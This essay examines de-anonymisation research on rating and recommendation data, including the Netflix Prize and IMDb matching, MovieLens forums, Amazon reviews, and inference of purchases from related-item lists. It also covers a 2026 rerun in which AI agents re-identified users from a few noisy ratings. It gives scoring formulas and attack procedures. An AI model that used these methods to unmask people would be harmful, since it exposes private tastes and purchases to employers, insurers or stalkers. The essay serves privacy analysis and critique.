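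The permitted error of ten percent is only 0.4 of a star on a scale from one to five, so the guarantee covers people whose ratings the attacker knows almost exactly. It also holds only if the target's record is in the file.

Their other theorem concerns learning about someone without finding that person's row. It assumes that people who agree about several rare films agree about much else. They checked this assumption on the Netflix data too. When more than three quarters of the known films were rare and the errors were below 10%, a record that closely fitted the auxiliary data was usually similar to the target's whole record, so an attacker who picked the wrong record would still have learned a good deal about the target.

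### Tests on the Netflix data

To measure how often the weighted program works, Narayanan and Shmatikov picked random records from the file and used a few ratings from each as simulated auxiliary data. They blurred or omitted the dates, made some entries wrong, and checked whether the program returned the original record.

| What the attacker knows | Dates | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|---|
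| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong | within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings | within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, of which 6 are right | none | 84% |

In all three rows the correct entries had the exact number of stars. Other runs allowed an error of one star as well.

Two ratings can be enough to identify a subscriber because their dates rule out many other people. If two blockbusters had 150,000 raters each, spread evenly over six years, about 480 people would have rated each film in a given week. The expected number of other subscribers who rated both films in the right weeks would be about 0.5. For two films of average popularity, it would be less than 0.001. Matching the star ratings as well would reduce both numbers further.

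The program failed for 32% of subscribers, far more than expected from this calculation for most pairs of films, probably because ratings cluster in time. People rate new releases in the same few weeks, and a new subscriber may rate dozens of films in one evening. Even for the subscribers the program could not identify, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information on average, equivalent to choosing among about eight people.

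Giving the program a rough count of the films the target had rated, correct to within 50%, more than doubled its success rate in some cases. Even in the worst case the researchers tried, the attacker gained more than half of the 19 bits of information needed to single out one subscriber.

### Sampling and perturbation

Netflix had published only a sample, so the program might pick out someone else's record when the target's was missing. The researchers tested this by taking some ratings from a record, deleting that record from the file and running the program again. The program should then have reported no match. They write that it succeeded with high probability whether or not the record was in the file.

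As with the forum accounts, precision also depends on how many targets have a record to find, and only about one Netflix subscriber in eight did. If the program were wrong 1% of the time whether or not the target had a record, 93% of its matches for randomly chosen subscribers would be correct. At 5%, only 73% would be. The attacker can raise precision by requiring the best match to have a bigger lead or by learning more about the target.

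The number of ratings per subscriber was also odd. Netflix said that it had chosen the subscribers at random. If so, people with few ratings should be the most common, and the number of subscribers should fall smoothly as the number of ratings rises. Instead it jumps, and thousands of people had rated more than a thousand films. Narayanan and Shmatikov guess that Netflix sampled only people with more than 20 ratings and deleted some films afterwards.

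This matters for the results because someone with only five ratings would give an attacker little information, and the file probably contains few such people. The figures of 99% and 68% therefore apply to fairly active raters. It also matters for a further theorem in the paper, roughly that if a random sample is sparse, the full dataset is probably sparse too. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a sample chosen some other way. But the sample would be misleading only if Netflix had left out the subscribers most similar to those it included, and nothing suggests that it did.

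To check how much Netflix had altered the data, the researchers asked some acquaintances for their rating histories from Netflix's website and found two of these people in the file. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other. These are upper limits because the subscribers may have changed some ratings themselves after Netflix took its snapshot. The researchers couldn't tell how many dates Netflix had altered or how many ratings it had deleted, but they suspect very few. They add that heavy alteration would have made the data much less useful for the contest.

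Netflix had told subscribers that they probably couldn't find their own records even if they knew all their ratings and dates, but the researchers found the records of these two acquaintances using that kind of information. These are the only cases in the study in which the researchers knew whose record they were looking for. However, they had hundreds of ratings for each acquaintance, so these cases don't confirm that two or eight ratings are enough.

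### The IMDb test

Narayanan and Shmatikov ran a test with outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate and review films in public, often under their real names. They collected data on only about 50 users because IMDb's terms of service restrict automated copying.

The IMDb data was messier than the simulated data. Many films on IMDb were not in the Netflix file, and some users had commented on a film without rating it. Some people rate a film on both sites on the same day, but others do so whenever they have time, so the two dates may be unrelated. However, the researchers could use all of a person's IMDb ratings, which could cover far more than eight films.

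The program found strong matches for two of the users. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 above for the other. The first match came mainly from the star ratings and the second mainly from the rating dates. For nearly all the other users, the lead was 2 standard deviations or less.

The researchers then examined what one matched record revealed beyond the person's public ratings. They found strong opinions on political documentaries and religious films, and ratings of two titles with gay themes. In the preprint, they drew conclusions about his politics and joked about his weight because he disliked a film about fast food. In the published version, they dropped the joke and warned against drawing inferences from film preferences alone. They argued that many people would consider such ratings sensitive, and that the person should decide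 whether to reveal them. This argument is better because a low rating is weak evidence about the viewer, but an employer or a relative might still draw strong conclusions from it.

### What the evidence supports

In a note on the work, the editor of KDnuggets (2007), a newsletter for data miners, objected that two matches among a few dozen users were far from exposing everyone in the file, and thought the method might reveal "extreme few". Wired's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007) also stressed that the researchers had de-anonymised only sampled subscribers who had also rated films on IMDb, not the whole dataset.

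Both are right about what the test did, and Narayanan and Shmatikov themselves call it a proof of concept that implies nothing about the percentage of IMDb users who can be found. But most of the 50 users tested were probably not in the file. Even if all 50 had been Netflix subscribers, only about six would have been in it on average, and if half had been subscribers, about three. Two matches out of three to six would be a respectable result. Nobody knows how many of the 50 were in the file, so this can't settle how well the method worked, and the sample is too small to support any percentage.

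A more serious objection is that nobody confirmed either match. The researchers had no way to check them, so they relied on the size of the lead. A lead of 28 standard deviations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the usual tables for converting standard deviations into probabilities assume a bell curve, and these scores don't follow one. Most records contain few of the films, so most scores are near zero and a few are much higher.

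The other 48 or so users provide a better check. Most of them probably had no record in the file, so their results show roughly how large a lead the wrong record tends to get, and it was nearly always 2 or less. Leads of 15 and 28 are far larger, so coincidence is a poor explanation for them, though the matches are not certain.

A lead of up to 2 would also have passed the threshold of 1.5 used in the simulations, so the researchers must have applied a stricter standard to the IMDb users. Anyone repeating the attack without confirmed identities to check against would need to do the same.

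The simulated results have a different weakness. Narayanan and Shmatikov took the auxiliary data from the Netflix records themselves and then added errors, so apart from those errors, the attacker always started with films the target had rated on Netflix. They point out that noise in the attacker's memory and noise in the published data have the same effect on the program, and they tested several amounts of it. This addresses how accurate an attacker's information would be, but not which films an attacker would know about.

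Colleagues mostly talk about films that everyone has seen. The researchers drew the films the attacker knew either evenly from each person's list or only from films outside the top 100 or 500, and found that popularity made a noticeable but modest difference. They also concede that a chat at work is most useful to an attacker if it includes a few films outside the top 100, so a colleague who knew only blockbusters would do worse than the results in the table. A colleague is also more likely to know when someone watched a film than when they rated it, which is the date in the file. The row with no dates is therefore probably the best guide to what an acquaintance could do, and in that row the attacker needed six correct films that weren't hits.

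Much of the disagreement arises because people have different attacks in mind. KDnuggets considered exposing subscribers in bulk, which would require public ratings for a large share of them. Narayanan and Shmatikov were more worried about a boss who looks up one employee after a casual conversation. The evidence for this targeted attack is much better than the two unconfirmed matches that support the bulk attack, since a targeted attacker can choose the target, ask more questions and check the result against other things they know.

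The researchers also reject the argument that most people don't mind who sees their film ratings, because they think what matters is whether the release could harm any subscriber. They add that the harm can last. If someone links Ana to her Netflix record and she later opens an account elsewhere under an invented name, she can't discuss many of the films in that record without revealing who she is. A group of subscribers sued Netflix over the release in 2009.

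Contestants had their own reason to identify subscribers. Netflix had withheld some ratings to test the entries, and anyone who discovered them could have tuned a program to match. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that knowing the true ratings of about 1.1% of subscribers would lower the leaders' error score of 0.87 by 0.01, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place. That estimate treats the score as a simple average, but it is the square root of an average of squared errors, so the share needed is nearer 2.3%, or about 11,000 people. Cheating on that scale would have been hard to hide, since the winners had to submit their method for inspection. The easiest source of the ratings would have been the subscribers themselves, many of whom were happy to share them.

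In their 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that companies should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals, instead of critics having to show that somebody can. That rule would have changed the Netflix debate, in which the critics had data on only 50 IMDb users because they respected the site's terms. It would also nearly ban publishing detailed ratings, because no company can list everything that a subscriber's friends and colleagues know.

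### The 2026 rerun with AI agents

Ko and colleagues repeated the simulated attack to find out whether an AI agent could do it without a purpose-built algorithm. They drew three random samples of 1,000 users from the Netflix file. For each target they took two, four, six or eight ratings, changed the stars by one in half of the cases and moved each date by up to 21 days. The agents received these ratings, the 1,000 records and a general instruction to compare films, stars, dates and overall patterns. They could run code but couldn't search the web. Ko and colleagues also ran the 2008 method on the same task, with two settings for the size of the date error it allowed.

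| Ratings known | 2008 method, 14 days | 2008 method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more ratings, every method identified nearly every subscriber, so the agents' achievement there was doing it without a specialist to design the matching. They could write their own code, though, and may well have rebuilt something like the 2008 score.

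In the last row, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of users from two noisy ratings. The paper's abstract compares this with 56.0% for the 2008 method, but 60.2% is a fairer comparison, which leaves a gap of 19 points. The 56.0% figure uses a 14-day setting, which treats some correct ratings as mismatches because the dates were up to 21 days out. Ko and colleagues looked at failed runs and found that Claude often left several plausible candidates without choosing one, whereas GPT-5 used weak clues, such as how close the dates were, to choose.

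GPT-5 may have done better partly because it guesses more readily. Each pool contained exactly one correct record, and the success rate treats a wrong answer the same as no answer. The 2008 method uses a threshold to decide whether to answer, which is useful when the target may be missing from the file but does not improve the score in this test. An attacker using real data would want to know how often GPT-5 was wrong when it sounded sure.

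Claude's result with two ratings varied by 19 points either way across the three draws, so its shortfall against the 2008 method means little. Claude also did better with four ratings than with six, which is probably noise too.

All of these figures come from pools about 480 times smaller than the original file. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes 10 bits of information, compared with 19 for the whole dataset, so two noisy ratings that fit only the target in a pool of 1,000 could fit other people in the full file. In the earlier example of two films with 150,000 raters each, if people rated them evenly over the six years, about 18 other subscribers in the full file would have rated both films within 21 days of the right dates, compared with an average of 0.04 in a pool of 1,000. Matching the star ratings as well would reduce both numbers. The 79.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of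 the share of all Netflix subscribers whom an agent could identify from two ratings. It isn't comparable with the 68% from 2008 either, since that test used the full file but had exact stars and dates within three days.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and these might do better with two ratings. The possible improvement is limited, though, because any method has to guess when two people in the pool fit the noisy ratings equally well.

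## MovieLens and Amazon: matching private records to public posts and reviews

In most of the Netflix tests, the researchers took the auxiliary data from the same records they were trying to find. A real attacker has to get it elsewhere, and many people never leave enough of it. Frankowski and colleagues had already run a test with real outside data in *You are what you say*, published on 6 August 2006, eight weeks before Netflix released its ratings.

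### Forum posts and MovieLens ratings

MovieLens had a public forum where members discussed films, and private records of each member's ratings. Frankowski's team, who worked with the site, asked whether the films a person mentioned in the forum were enough to identify that person's rating record. A mention is weaker evidence than a public rating because it doesn't always reveal how many stars the person gave the film or when they rated it.

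The simplest way to use mentions is to keep only the records that contain every film the person mentioned. According to *An Abstract View on the De-anonymization Process* (2019), this was enough to identify some of the users. But it can rule out the right record, because people also mention films they haven't rated. If each film Ana Ruiz mentions has a 90% chance of being in her record, the chance that all eight films in her posts are there is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so this method would discard her record more than half the time. A method that ranks records by how well they fit can still find the right one when a few films are missing.

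The researchers report that their algorithms could re-identify "a large proportion" of the forum's users. The setting helped, because people who posted in the MovieLens forum were MovieLens users, so nearly all of them probably had a record to find. An outsider trying to match a partial release to posters on another site would do worse. But the researchers could check their matches against the site's own accounts, which Narayanan and Shmatikov could not do with IMDb.

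They also tested whether a publisher could protect users by hiding some of the data before release, but found that this required impractically extensive changes. This is probably because of the long tail of less popular films. Most Netflix subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 500 most popular, and removing all films outside the top 500 would have deleted 97% of the catalogue.

Forum users can also try to protect themselves through misdirection, which means mentioning a few popular films they haven't rated. This worked, but holding back some mentions didn't, probably because an active poster mentions far more films than an attacker needs.

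Popular decoys make sense because they raise the ranking of the thousands of other people's records that contain them. Suppose Ana has mentioned two films with 30,000 raters each, which have a weight of 0.097 apiece in the Netflix attack, and adds two blockbusters she hasn't rated, which have a weight of 0.084 apiece. Her own record scores 0.194, but the record of anyone who has rated both blockbusters and just one of her real films scores 0.265 and ranks above hers.

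If she has instead mentioned five obscure films with 1,000 raters each, her record scores 0.72, and a stranger who has rated both blockbusters would also need to have rated four of the five obscure films to beat her score. So misdirection probably protects casual posters better than enthusiasts, at least against an attacker who uses that scoring method. It also requires posters to tell other forum members that they know films they have never rated, and the publisher can't do it for them.

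### Netflix records and Amazon reviews

*Who's Watching?*, a 2018 course project by four MIT students (Archie, Gershon and colleagues), tried to link the Netflix file to film and television reviews on Amazon, which are public and often carry the reviewer's name. To reduce computing time, they used only reviews and ratings from 2005, which left 438,032 Netflix subscribers and 7,905 Amazon reviewers, or about 3.5 billion possible pairs.

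Titles were hard to match because Amazon's sellers write their own product names. The students removed punctuation and words like "DVD", converted Roman numerals to Arabic ones, and found 8,376 titles that appeared on both sites.

They then looked for exact matches, meaning the same film with the same number of stars on the same day:

| Exact matches between two accounts | Pairs of accounts |
|---|---|
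| 1 | 355,909 |
| 2 | 1,649 |
| 3 | 133 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 or more | 32 |

Nearly all of these matches must be coincidences. The average Amazon reviewer had an exact match with 45 Netflix accounts, at most one or two of which could belong to the reviewer. Even five or more exact matches don't reliably show that an account belongs to a reviewer. One Amazon reviewer, who ran a DVD blog and mostly reviewed popular titles, accounted for 12 of the 32 pairs at the bottom of the table. Unless the blogger had several Netflix accounts, at least 11 of those pairs are wrong. The pair with the most exact matches, 12, was also one of the blogger's. The students attributed the blogger's matches to popular titles, though one of the accounts could have been the blogger's own.

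To deal with popular films, they also gave pairs of accounts a similarity score:

Similarity = Σ R(m) × (2 − |difference in stars|) / (days apart / 10 + 1)²

The sum runs over the films that both accounts rated. R(m) measures rarity in bits and equals −log₂ of the product of film m's share of all Amazon reviews and its share of all Netflix ratings. A film with a share of one in 1,000 on each site has an R of 19.9, so it earns 39.9 points if the stars and day agree and 10 points if the dates are ten days apart. A film a hundred times rarer on both sites would earn 66.4 points for perfect agreement. Ratings more than two stars apart subtract points, whereas the Netflix attack never subtracted any.

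The students computed the score only for pairs with at least one exact match or at least five films that both accounts had given the same star rating. They then examined the top-scoring pairs and reported two likely matches.

One of these matches looks very convincing. The Amazon account had 46 reviews, the Netflix account had 78 ratings, and 43 titles appeared in both. If the 78 had been drawn at random from the 8,376 titles that appear in both datasets, the expected overlap would have been 0.4. Chance overlap would be higher for popular films, but the 43 were mostly old and rarely reviewed. The two ratings were identical for 35 of the 43 and one star apart for the rest, and almost every pair of dates fell in the same month.

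The other match is much weaker than the students' phrase "highly likely" suggests. The Netflix account had 7,597 ratings, covering 43% of the titles in the Netflix file, so it would overlap heavily with almost any reviewer. It included 141 of the Amazon reviewer's 155 titles, but the star ratings matched on only 76 of them, and the score per shared film was about a tenth of that for the other pair. The best evidence for the match is that more than half of the ratings fell within a month of the Amazon review, compared with the one in six or so expected if the dates had been unrelated and spread evenly over the year.

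Archie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be certain of either match without private data from the two companies or contact with the account owners. Their introduction still has the placeholder "NUMBER OF USERS" where the count of matches should be, so the project was evidently unfinished when they posted it.

The low number of matches still suggests that few people reviewed the same films on both sites at about the same time. If one in ten of the 7,905 reviewers subscribed to Netflix, and one subscriber in eight was in the file, about 100 of them would have had a record in it. The students found one good match and one doubtful one. They searched a single year and a small fraction of the possible pairs, so a more thorough search would surely find more.

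### Linking film, book and music ratings

A more ambitious claim is that an attacker doesn't need the same films in both sources, because taste carries over from one kind of item to another. Torres and Olivares (2024), in *De-Anonymizing Users across Rating Datasets via Record Linkage and Quasi-Identifier Attacks*, say they linked users across three public datasets: a MovieLens release with 6,040 users, the Book-Crossing set of book ratings with 278,858 users, and listening counts from the music service Last.fm.

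They treated each person's ratings as a list of numbers and compared lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the numbers rise and fall together. They then linked records using the Fellegi–Sunter model, a standard method. It divides the probability of a given similarity if two records belong to the same person by its probability if they don't, takes the logarithm, and links the pair if the result exceeds a threshold.

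For films and books they report 82% precision and 76% recall. The figures were 75% and 69% for films and music, 79% and 71% for books and music, and 68% and 62% for all three linked at once. It would be alarming if a list of star ratings for books could identify someone's film ratings, as these results imply, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of people known to be in both datasets. Torres and Olivares refer to a subset of users whose identities "were known across datasets", but don't explain where this subset came from. The three sites are unrelated, and their public releases use pseudonymous IDs.

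The similarity measures don't make sense for this task either. One of the alternatives tested, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items both people rated by the number that at least one of them rated. A film dataset and a book dataset have no items in common, so by the paper's own definition every pair should score zero. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.72, against 0.79 for cosine similarity.

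Cosine similarity has the opposite problem, as it is high for almost everyone. In the paper's example of one linked user, the first five film ratings are 5, 4, 3, 5, 4 and the first five book ratings are 4, 5, 4, 3, 5, which gives a similarity of 0.96. A stranger who gave every book three stars would score 0.98 against the same film ratings.

The evidence for that link is also too weak for the size of the dataset. The linking weight for the user's film and book records was 3.42. Even if this is a base-10 logarithm, the most generous reading, it multiplies the odds of a match by only about 2,600. With 278,858 book raters as candidates, the match would have about a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

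Tastes in films and books may well be related, but these figures are not good evidence that the relation can be used to identify anyone. The more trustworthy tests all used the same items in both datasets.

### Where auxiliary data comes from

Public reviews are the most convenient source because they list titles, star ratings and dates in much the same form as the released record, often with a name. However, they only exist for people who write reviews. A pseudonym doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer, since a site can reveal the real name by accident. In 2004, Amazon's Canadian site briefly revealed the identities of thousands of people who had posted book reviews anonymously (Lam, Frankowski and Riedl, *Do You Trust Your Recommendations?*, 2006).

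Posts in forums and on social media are messier, but language models now make them usable in bulk, which people posting about films in 2010 could not have expected. The Reddit film test by Lermen and colleagues depended on this. Public profiles are also useful for matching. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), a study of a released 10% sample of Australian patients' medical records, began with these profiles. Many list year of birth and gender, and the sample gave both for every patient.

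Friends and colleagues know things that never appear online, which makes them the most plausible source for an attack on one chosen person.

Before the Netflix release, Lam, Frankowski and Riedl suggested that Amazon might be able to recognise its former customers on a competitor's site and offer them incentives to return, but they did not test the idea. Such a company would have each customer's name, address and full purchase history, which would be far better auxiliary data than the eight ratings in the Netflix simulations.

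Data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, could in principle do the same with purchase records, but they mostly have an easier method. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a booming market in linking different companies' databases, mostly without sophisticated de-anonymisation, because the records carry "anonymous identifiers" such as hashed phone numbers or e-mail addresses. Two companies that hash the same e-mail address in the same way can join their records directly. Ratings datasets for researchers don't usually include such identifiers. If they did, the matching methods in the previous sections would be unnecessary.

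A publisher can't list in advance the sources someone could use to re-identify people in its data, because these sources differ from person to person and include unrecorded conversations. It could check the data against the big review sites before release, as Netflix could have done with IMDb, but a result of no matches would only apply to those sites as they were that day.

The public sources also grow after the release, while the released file stays the same. Archie and colleagues took their Amazon reviews from a collection that other researchers had gathered and described in 2015, nine years after Netflix published its ratings. They downloaded the Netflix file in April 2018 from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. A new public dataset can also connect records that have nothing in common. For example, someone might link a nameless rating record to a pseudonymous Reddit account,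 and that account to a LinkedIn profile.

### How much people leave in two places

The Reddit test by Lermen and colleagues gives the best available measure of how many of the same films people mention in different places. On average, users had mentioned only 2.5 films in both the main community and the smaller ones, and 48% had mentioned just one in both. The Netflix simulations with the best results used eight films per person.

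At 90% precision, the system matched 8.5% of the 9,781 users, or about 830. The researchers had excluded anyone whose two halves had no film in common, so the rate for everybody who posts about films would be lower. They also created the pairs by splitting single accounts in two, which makes matching easier in some ways, since a person probably behaves more consistently within one account than across accounts on two sites.

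It may also have made matching harder, because people who post in both a general community and a specialist one may deliberately discuss mainstream films in one and horror in the other. Ratings sites would give more overlap, since many people rate everything they watch. Thousands of MovieLens users have done so, and Lam and colleagues found many people willing to supply hundreds of ratings.

Suppose that one in 20 subscribers in a release like Netflix's discusses films online, and that an attacker could match 8.5% of those. The attacker would match about 0.4% of the subscribers in the file, or about 2,000 people. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the attacker would also collect false matches from the many film fans who were never in the file. Much of the disagreement about these attacks comes from which result people focus on. A publisher may call the data anonymous because the share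 is only 0.4%, while a privacy researcher may be concerned about the 2,000 people.

### Do the demonstrations exaggerate the risk?

Sceptics argue that published attacks make re-identification look easier and more common than it is. One reason they give, which also came up in the dispute over the two IMDb matches, is that auxiliary data usually covers only a fraction of the people in a release.

For bulk attacks on ratings, the evidence supports the sceptics. The MIT students found at most two people among nearly 8,000 reviewers, and Lermen and colleagues missed more than 90% of a group they had selected for having something in common. The high success rates, including the 99% for Netflix, apply only when the attacker already knows enough about a person whose record is in the file.

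As in the Netflix case, the argument is much weaker when the attacker starts with a particular person. The average risk across all subscribers also hides the much higher risk to people who enjoy talking about films.

A related complaint is that nearly all known attacks on ratings are by researchers, who want to show that attacks are possible and have little reason to publish failures. This probably biases the record. For example, the MIT students reported their two best cases out of billions of pairs, and Torres and Olivares's results look too good to be true.

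But a count of public cases leaves out any that were kept secret. An insurer or a stalker who identified someone would have no reason to announce it, and the victim would often never find out. Researchers also hold back in ways that an attacker would not. Narayanan and Shmatikov kept to IMDb's terms of service, and Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask anyone on Reddit or Hacker News who was really pseudonymous. Sceptics can fairly answer that widespread abuse would probably have surfaced by now in a leak or a lawsuit. Neither side knows how often it happens, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out.

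The sceptics' best evidence is a US government test on about 15,000 health records, which produced two correct matches. The test was a real attack with a checked result, and it suggests that careful preparation of the data can protect against re-identification.

It doesn't carry over to ratings, though. The health rules blur a few fields, whereas in a ratings file the films can identify someone. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that making a few attributes coarser doesn't protect data with hundreds or thousands of observations per person. Their results support this, since the Netflix attack still identified most subscribers without any dates. The same objection applies to detailed medical histories, because a record of every prescription and visit is more like a ratings file than like the records in the government test.

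Narayanan and Shmatikov do see some value in removing names, because it can "keep honest people honest". It can stop a company's employees from idly looking up somebody they know, provided the company also controls and audits access. A public download has no such controls, so this benefit mostly disappears when a company publishes the file.

Whether a list of films or other preferences is worth the effort of an attack depends on the subject and sometimes on the date. Lam and colleagues point out that some people are happy to share their taste in music, while a leak of medical preferences could reach an employer or insurer. A scientist may want to hide which papers she is reading until she publishes her own paper, which lists them. AI agents have reduced the effort, since they can do much of the searching for a few dollars, but they still need a person's public reviews to overlap with the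 private records.

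## Hunch, LibraryThing and Amazon: purchases inferred from public recommendations

The attacks on film ratings all started from a published file of individual records, which most companies never release. Many companies do publish lists of related products, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists combine the choices of thousands of customers and name nobody, so they seem harmless.

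Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *You Might Also Like* that an outsider can sometimes use public recommendations to work out what a particular customer has just bought. Two of the authors, Narayanan and Shmatikov, had earlier carried out the Netflix attack.

The attacker needs to know a few products the target already owns, and may get this auxiliary data from public reviews. They then repeatedly check those products' related-items lists. When the target buys something new, the site gains one more customer who owns both the new product and each of the old ones, so the new product may enter or climb several of those lists at about the same time. A rise in one list is weak evidence, since any customer could have caused it. If the product rises in enough of the lists at once, the attacker infers that the target bought it.

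In *You Might Also Like*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the paper, Calandrino gives the example of a Mozart fan who plays a Justin Bieber song, which makes the system rate Mozart and Bieber as slightly more similar.

The attack can't reveal purchases made before the attacker began watching, but it gives a rough date for each purchase it infers and doesn't require access to customer records, even anonymised ones.

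### A worked example with ten customers

The attack is easiest to follow on a site that publishes the covariance of each pair of products, which measures whether they share more buyers than chance would produce. For products i and t on a site with N customers,

Cov(i, t) = n_it / N − (n_i / N) × (n_t / N)

where n_i and n_t are the numbers of people who own each product and n_it is the number who own both.

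Suppose a bookshop has ten customers. Ana Ruiz owns a cookbook, a gardening guide and a chess manual, but not a popular thriller. She now buys a guide to divorce, which two other customers already own.

| Book | Owners | Owners who also have the divorce guide | Covariance before | Covariance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookbook | 5 | 1, then 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Gardening guide | 2 | 0, then 1 | −0.04 | 0.04 | +0.08 |
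| Chess manual | 1 | 0, then 1 | −0.02 | 0.07 | +0.09 |
| Thriller (not Ana's) | 6 | 2, then 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

When Ana buys the divorce guide, its covariance rises with each book she owns and falls with each book she doesn't. In general, one purchase adds (1 − n_i/N)/N to the purchased book's covariance with a book the buyer owns and subtracts (n_i/N)/N from its covariance with any other. If the buyer had owned the cookbook but neither of the other two, the first row would still have risen by 0.05, and the second and third would have fallen.

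An attacker who knows Ana owns the three books and sees all three rows rise can conclude that she bought the guide, as long as nobody else owns all three and nobody else bought anything that day.

### Why obscure items help and crowds hinder

On a real site, thousands of people buy things between updates, and a single purchase noticeably changes the recommendation data only if few other people own the products involved. Many shops rank related items by cosine similarity, which for purchases is the number of shared buyers divided by the square root of the product of the two buyer counts. If two obscure books have 20 buyers each and two people bought both, their similarity is 0.100. When someone who owns one of the books buys the other, it rises to 0.146. For two bestsellers with 20,000 buyers each and 2,000 in common, the same kind of purchase raises it from 0.10000 to 0.10005.

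Calandrino and colleagues gave more weight to obscure items, and to sets of known items from different genres. If a film rises in the related-items lists for both of the first two seasons of The Office, the second rise adds almost no evidence, because mostly the same people watched both seasons.

Other buyers also cause false alarms. Suppose an attacker watches the lists for five books Ana owns, and 10,000 other books could appear on them. If other customers' purchases move each book up each list on 5% of days, some book will rise on all five lists by chance about once every 320 days. If they do so on 50% of days, about 312 books will rise on all five every day. These figures assume the lists are independent. False alarms would be more common in practice because related books rise together.

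A slow update has the same effect as a crowd, since it mixes a month of everyone's purchases into one change.

### Hunch

Hunch was a recommendation site that asked its members multiple-choice questions about themselves. Its API, through which other programs could request data, gave the exact covariance for every pair of answers, about 12.5 million pairs in all, which was nearly ideal data for an attacker.

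Five volunteers each answered 20 questions. The researchers treated 15 of each person's answers as known and tried to infer the other five from changes in the covariances over the following weeks. At the most cautious settings, the program inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without a mistake. If the test users were the five volunteers, that is about eight of 25 answers, and eight correct inferences out of eight are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30%.

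The researchers also created eight simulated users with ten secret answers each. When the program had to guess every answer, it got 78% right. In a separate comparison it got 59 of the 80 right, while a standard statistical predictor, which guessed from the known answers and the site's published statistics, got 27. This comparison favours the attack. Real people's answers are related to each other, but the researchers apparently drew each simulated answer at random from the site's overall proportions. A simulated user's known answers therefore contained no information about the secret ones, and a predictor that relied on them was bound to do badly.

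The attack also required the target to answer the attacker's chosen questions in one sitting. The researchers suggested sending the target links to the questions but did not study how an attacker would persuade anyone to respond. The result is best read as showing what exact numbers can reveal under conditions that favour the attacker.

### LibraryThing and Last.fm

LibraryThing, where over a million members catalogued their books, published only ranked lists of related titles. It updated two lists for each book every day, one of common titles and one of obscure ones. The researchers followed three very active members for four months and assumed an attacker already knew 200 random books from each member's collection.

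The program made either 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy or 6 at 90%, depending on how much evidence it required. These users added 30 to 40 books a month, so the looser setting correctly found about a fifth of their new books and the stricter one 3 to 5%. Many of the errors came from public libraries with accounts on the site. When a library that owns all of the target's books and thousands of others adds a title, it changes the same recommendation lists, so the program can mistake the addition for the target's.

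Calandrino and colleagues argue that even the less accurate inferences can do harm, because an insurer or a suspicious spouse may act without being certain. That seems right when the book is sensitive, but a list that is half wrong would be poor evidence of anything else.

Inference was harder on the music site Last.fm, which had over 30 million monthly users, published few lists for unpopular tracks and normally updated them about once a month. During the six-month experiment, it changed its algorithm and updated the lists only once, after about four months. The researchers used the 500 most-played tracks of nine users as auxiliary data. For one user, the program made 2,612 inferences, of which 557 (21%) were right. Requiring stronger evidence raised accuracy to 70% but left only seven correct inferences.

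### Why the Amazon test was limited

Amazon does not publish customers' purchases, so the researchers could not check their inferences. Buying enough products to create realistic test customers would have cost too much. They instead used the items reviewed by each of a block of 999 prolific reviewers as auxiliary data, although people also review things they bought elsewhere and do not review everything they buy. For the 539 who were active, they collected the related-items lists daily for a month. Amazon's API returned only the top ten entries of each list, while the website showed 100 or more.

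They also collected sales ranks, which help identify which of two products someone has just bought. The lists change in the same way whether Ana owns A and buys B or owns B and buys A, but only the newly bought product's sales rank is likely to jump.

The program produced 290,182 inferences, or about 538 per reviewer in one month, so nearly all of them must be wrong. Only 787 had support from five or more of the reviewer's items, which is a much more believable number of purchases.

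The only evidence that any of the inferences were right is three cases in which the reviewer later reviewed the inferred item. In one, an older R&B album jumped from a sales rank of over 70,000 to under 15,000 in a day, and on the same day entered or climbed the lists of three items that one reviewer had written about. That reviewer posted a review of the album within two months, but had already reviewed several R&B albums, so the match could plausibly be a coincidence. The paper doesn't report how many of the 787 items the reviewers went on to review. Comparing that share with the rate for similar items the program had not picked would have given much better evidence than three examples.

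### A simulated shop with Netflix ratings

So that they could check their inferences, the researchers built a recommender similar to Amazon's and ran it on ratings from the Netflix Prize data. They ignored the stars and treated each rating as a purchase. They took 10,000 random subscribers and simulated publishing a daily list of 50 related films for each film, with exact similarity scores. The attacker knew a random half of each person's ratings. The test covered the roughly 1,570 people with at least 100 known ratings, who together rated about 1,510 films during the month.

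| Accuracy | Share of the month's ratings correctly inferred |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% |

The 4.5% of ratings inferred at 90% accuracy comes to about 68 ratings, so at most one person in 23 had a rating exposed that month. The test included only the more active users, because the rest of the sample had too few known ratings.

A conventional recommender would have ranked the typical inferred film outside its top 1,000 suggestions for that person, so the inferences were not just guesses from taste. The attack did best on obscure films. Unlike ordinary prediction, which works well for people who behave like everyone else, it works better on people with unusual habits, and it fails if the target isn't a customer.

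The researchers used only 10,000 subscribers because using the full file would have been too difficult. In the full file, most pairs of films, weighted by popularity, had dozens of people rating both on any single day. Narayanan writes in *You Might Also Like* (2011), a blog post about the paper, that outside Hunch the attacks worked on only a small proportion of users, and that people on larger sites are much safer.

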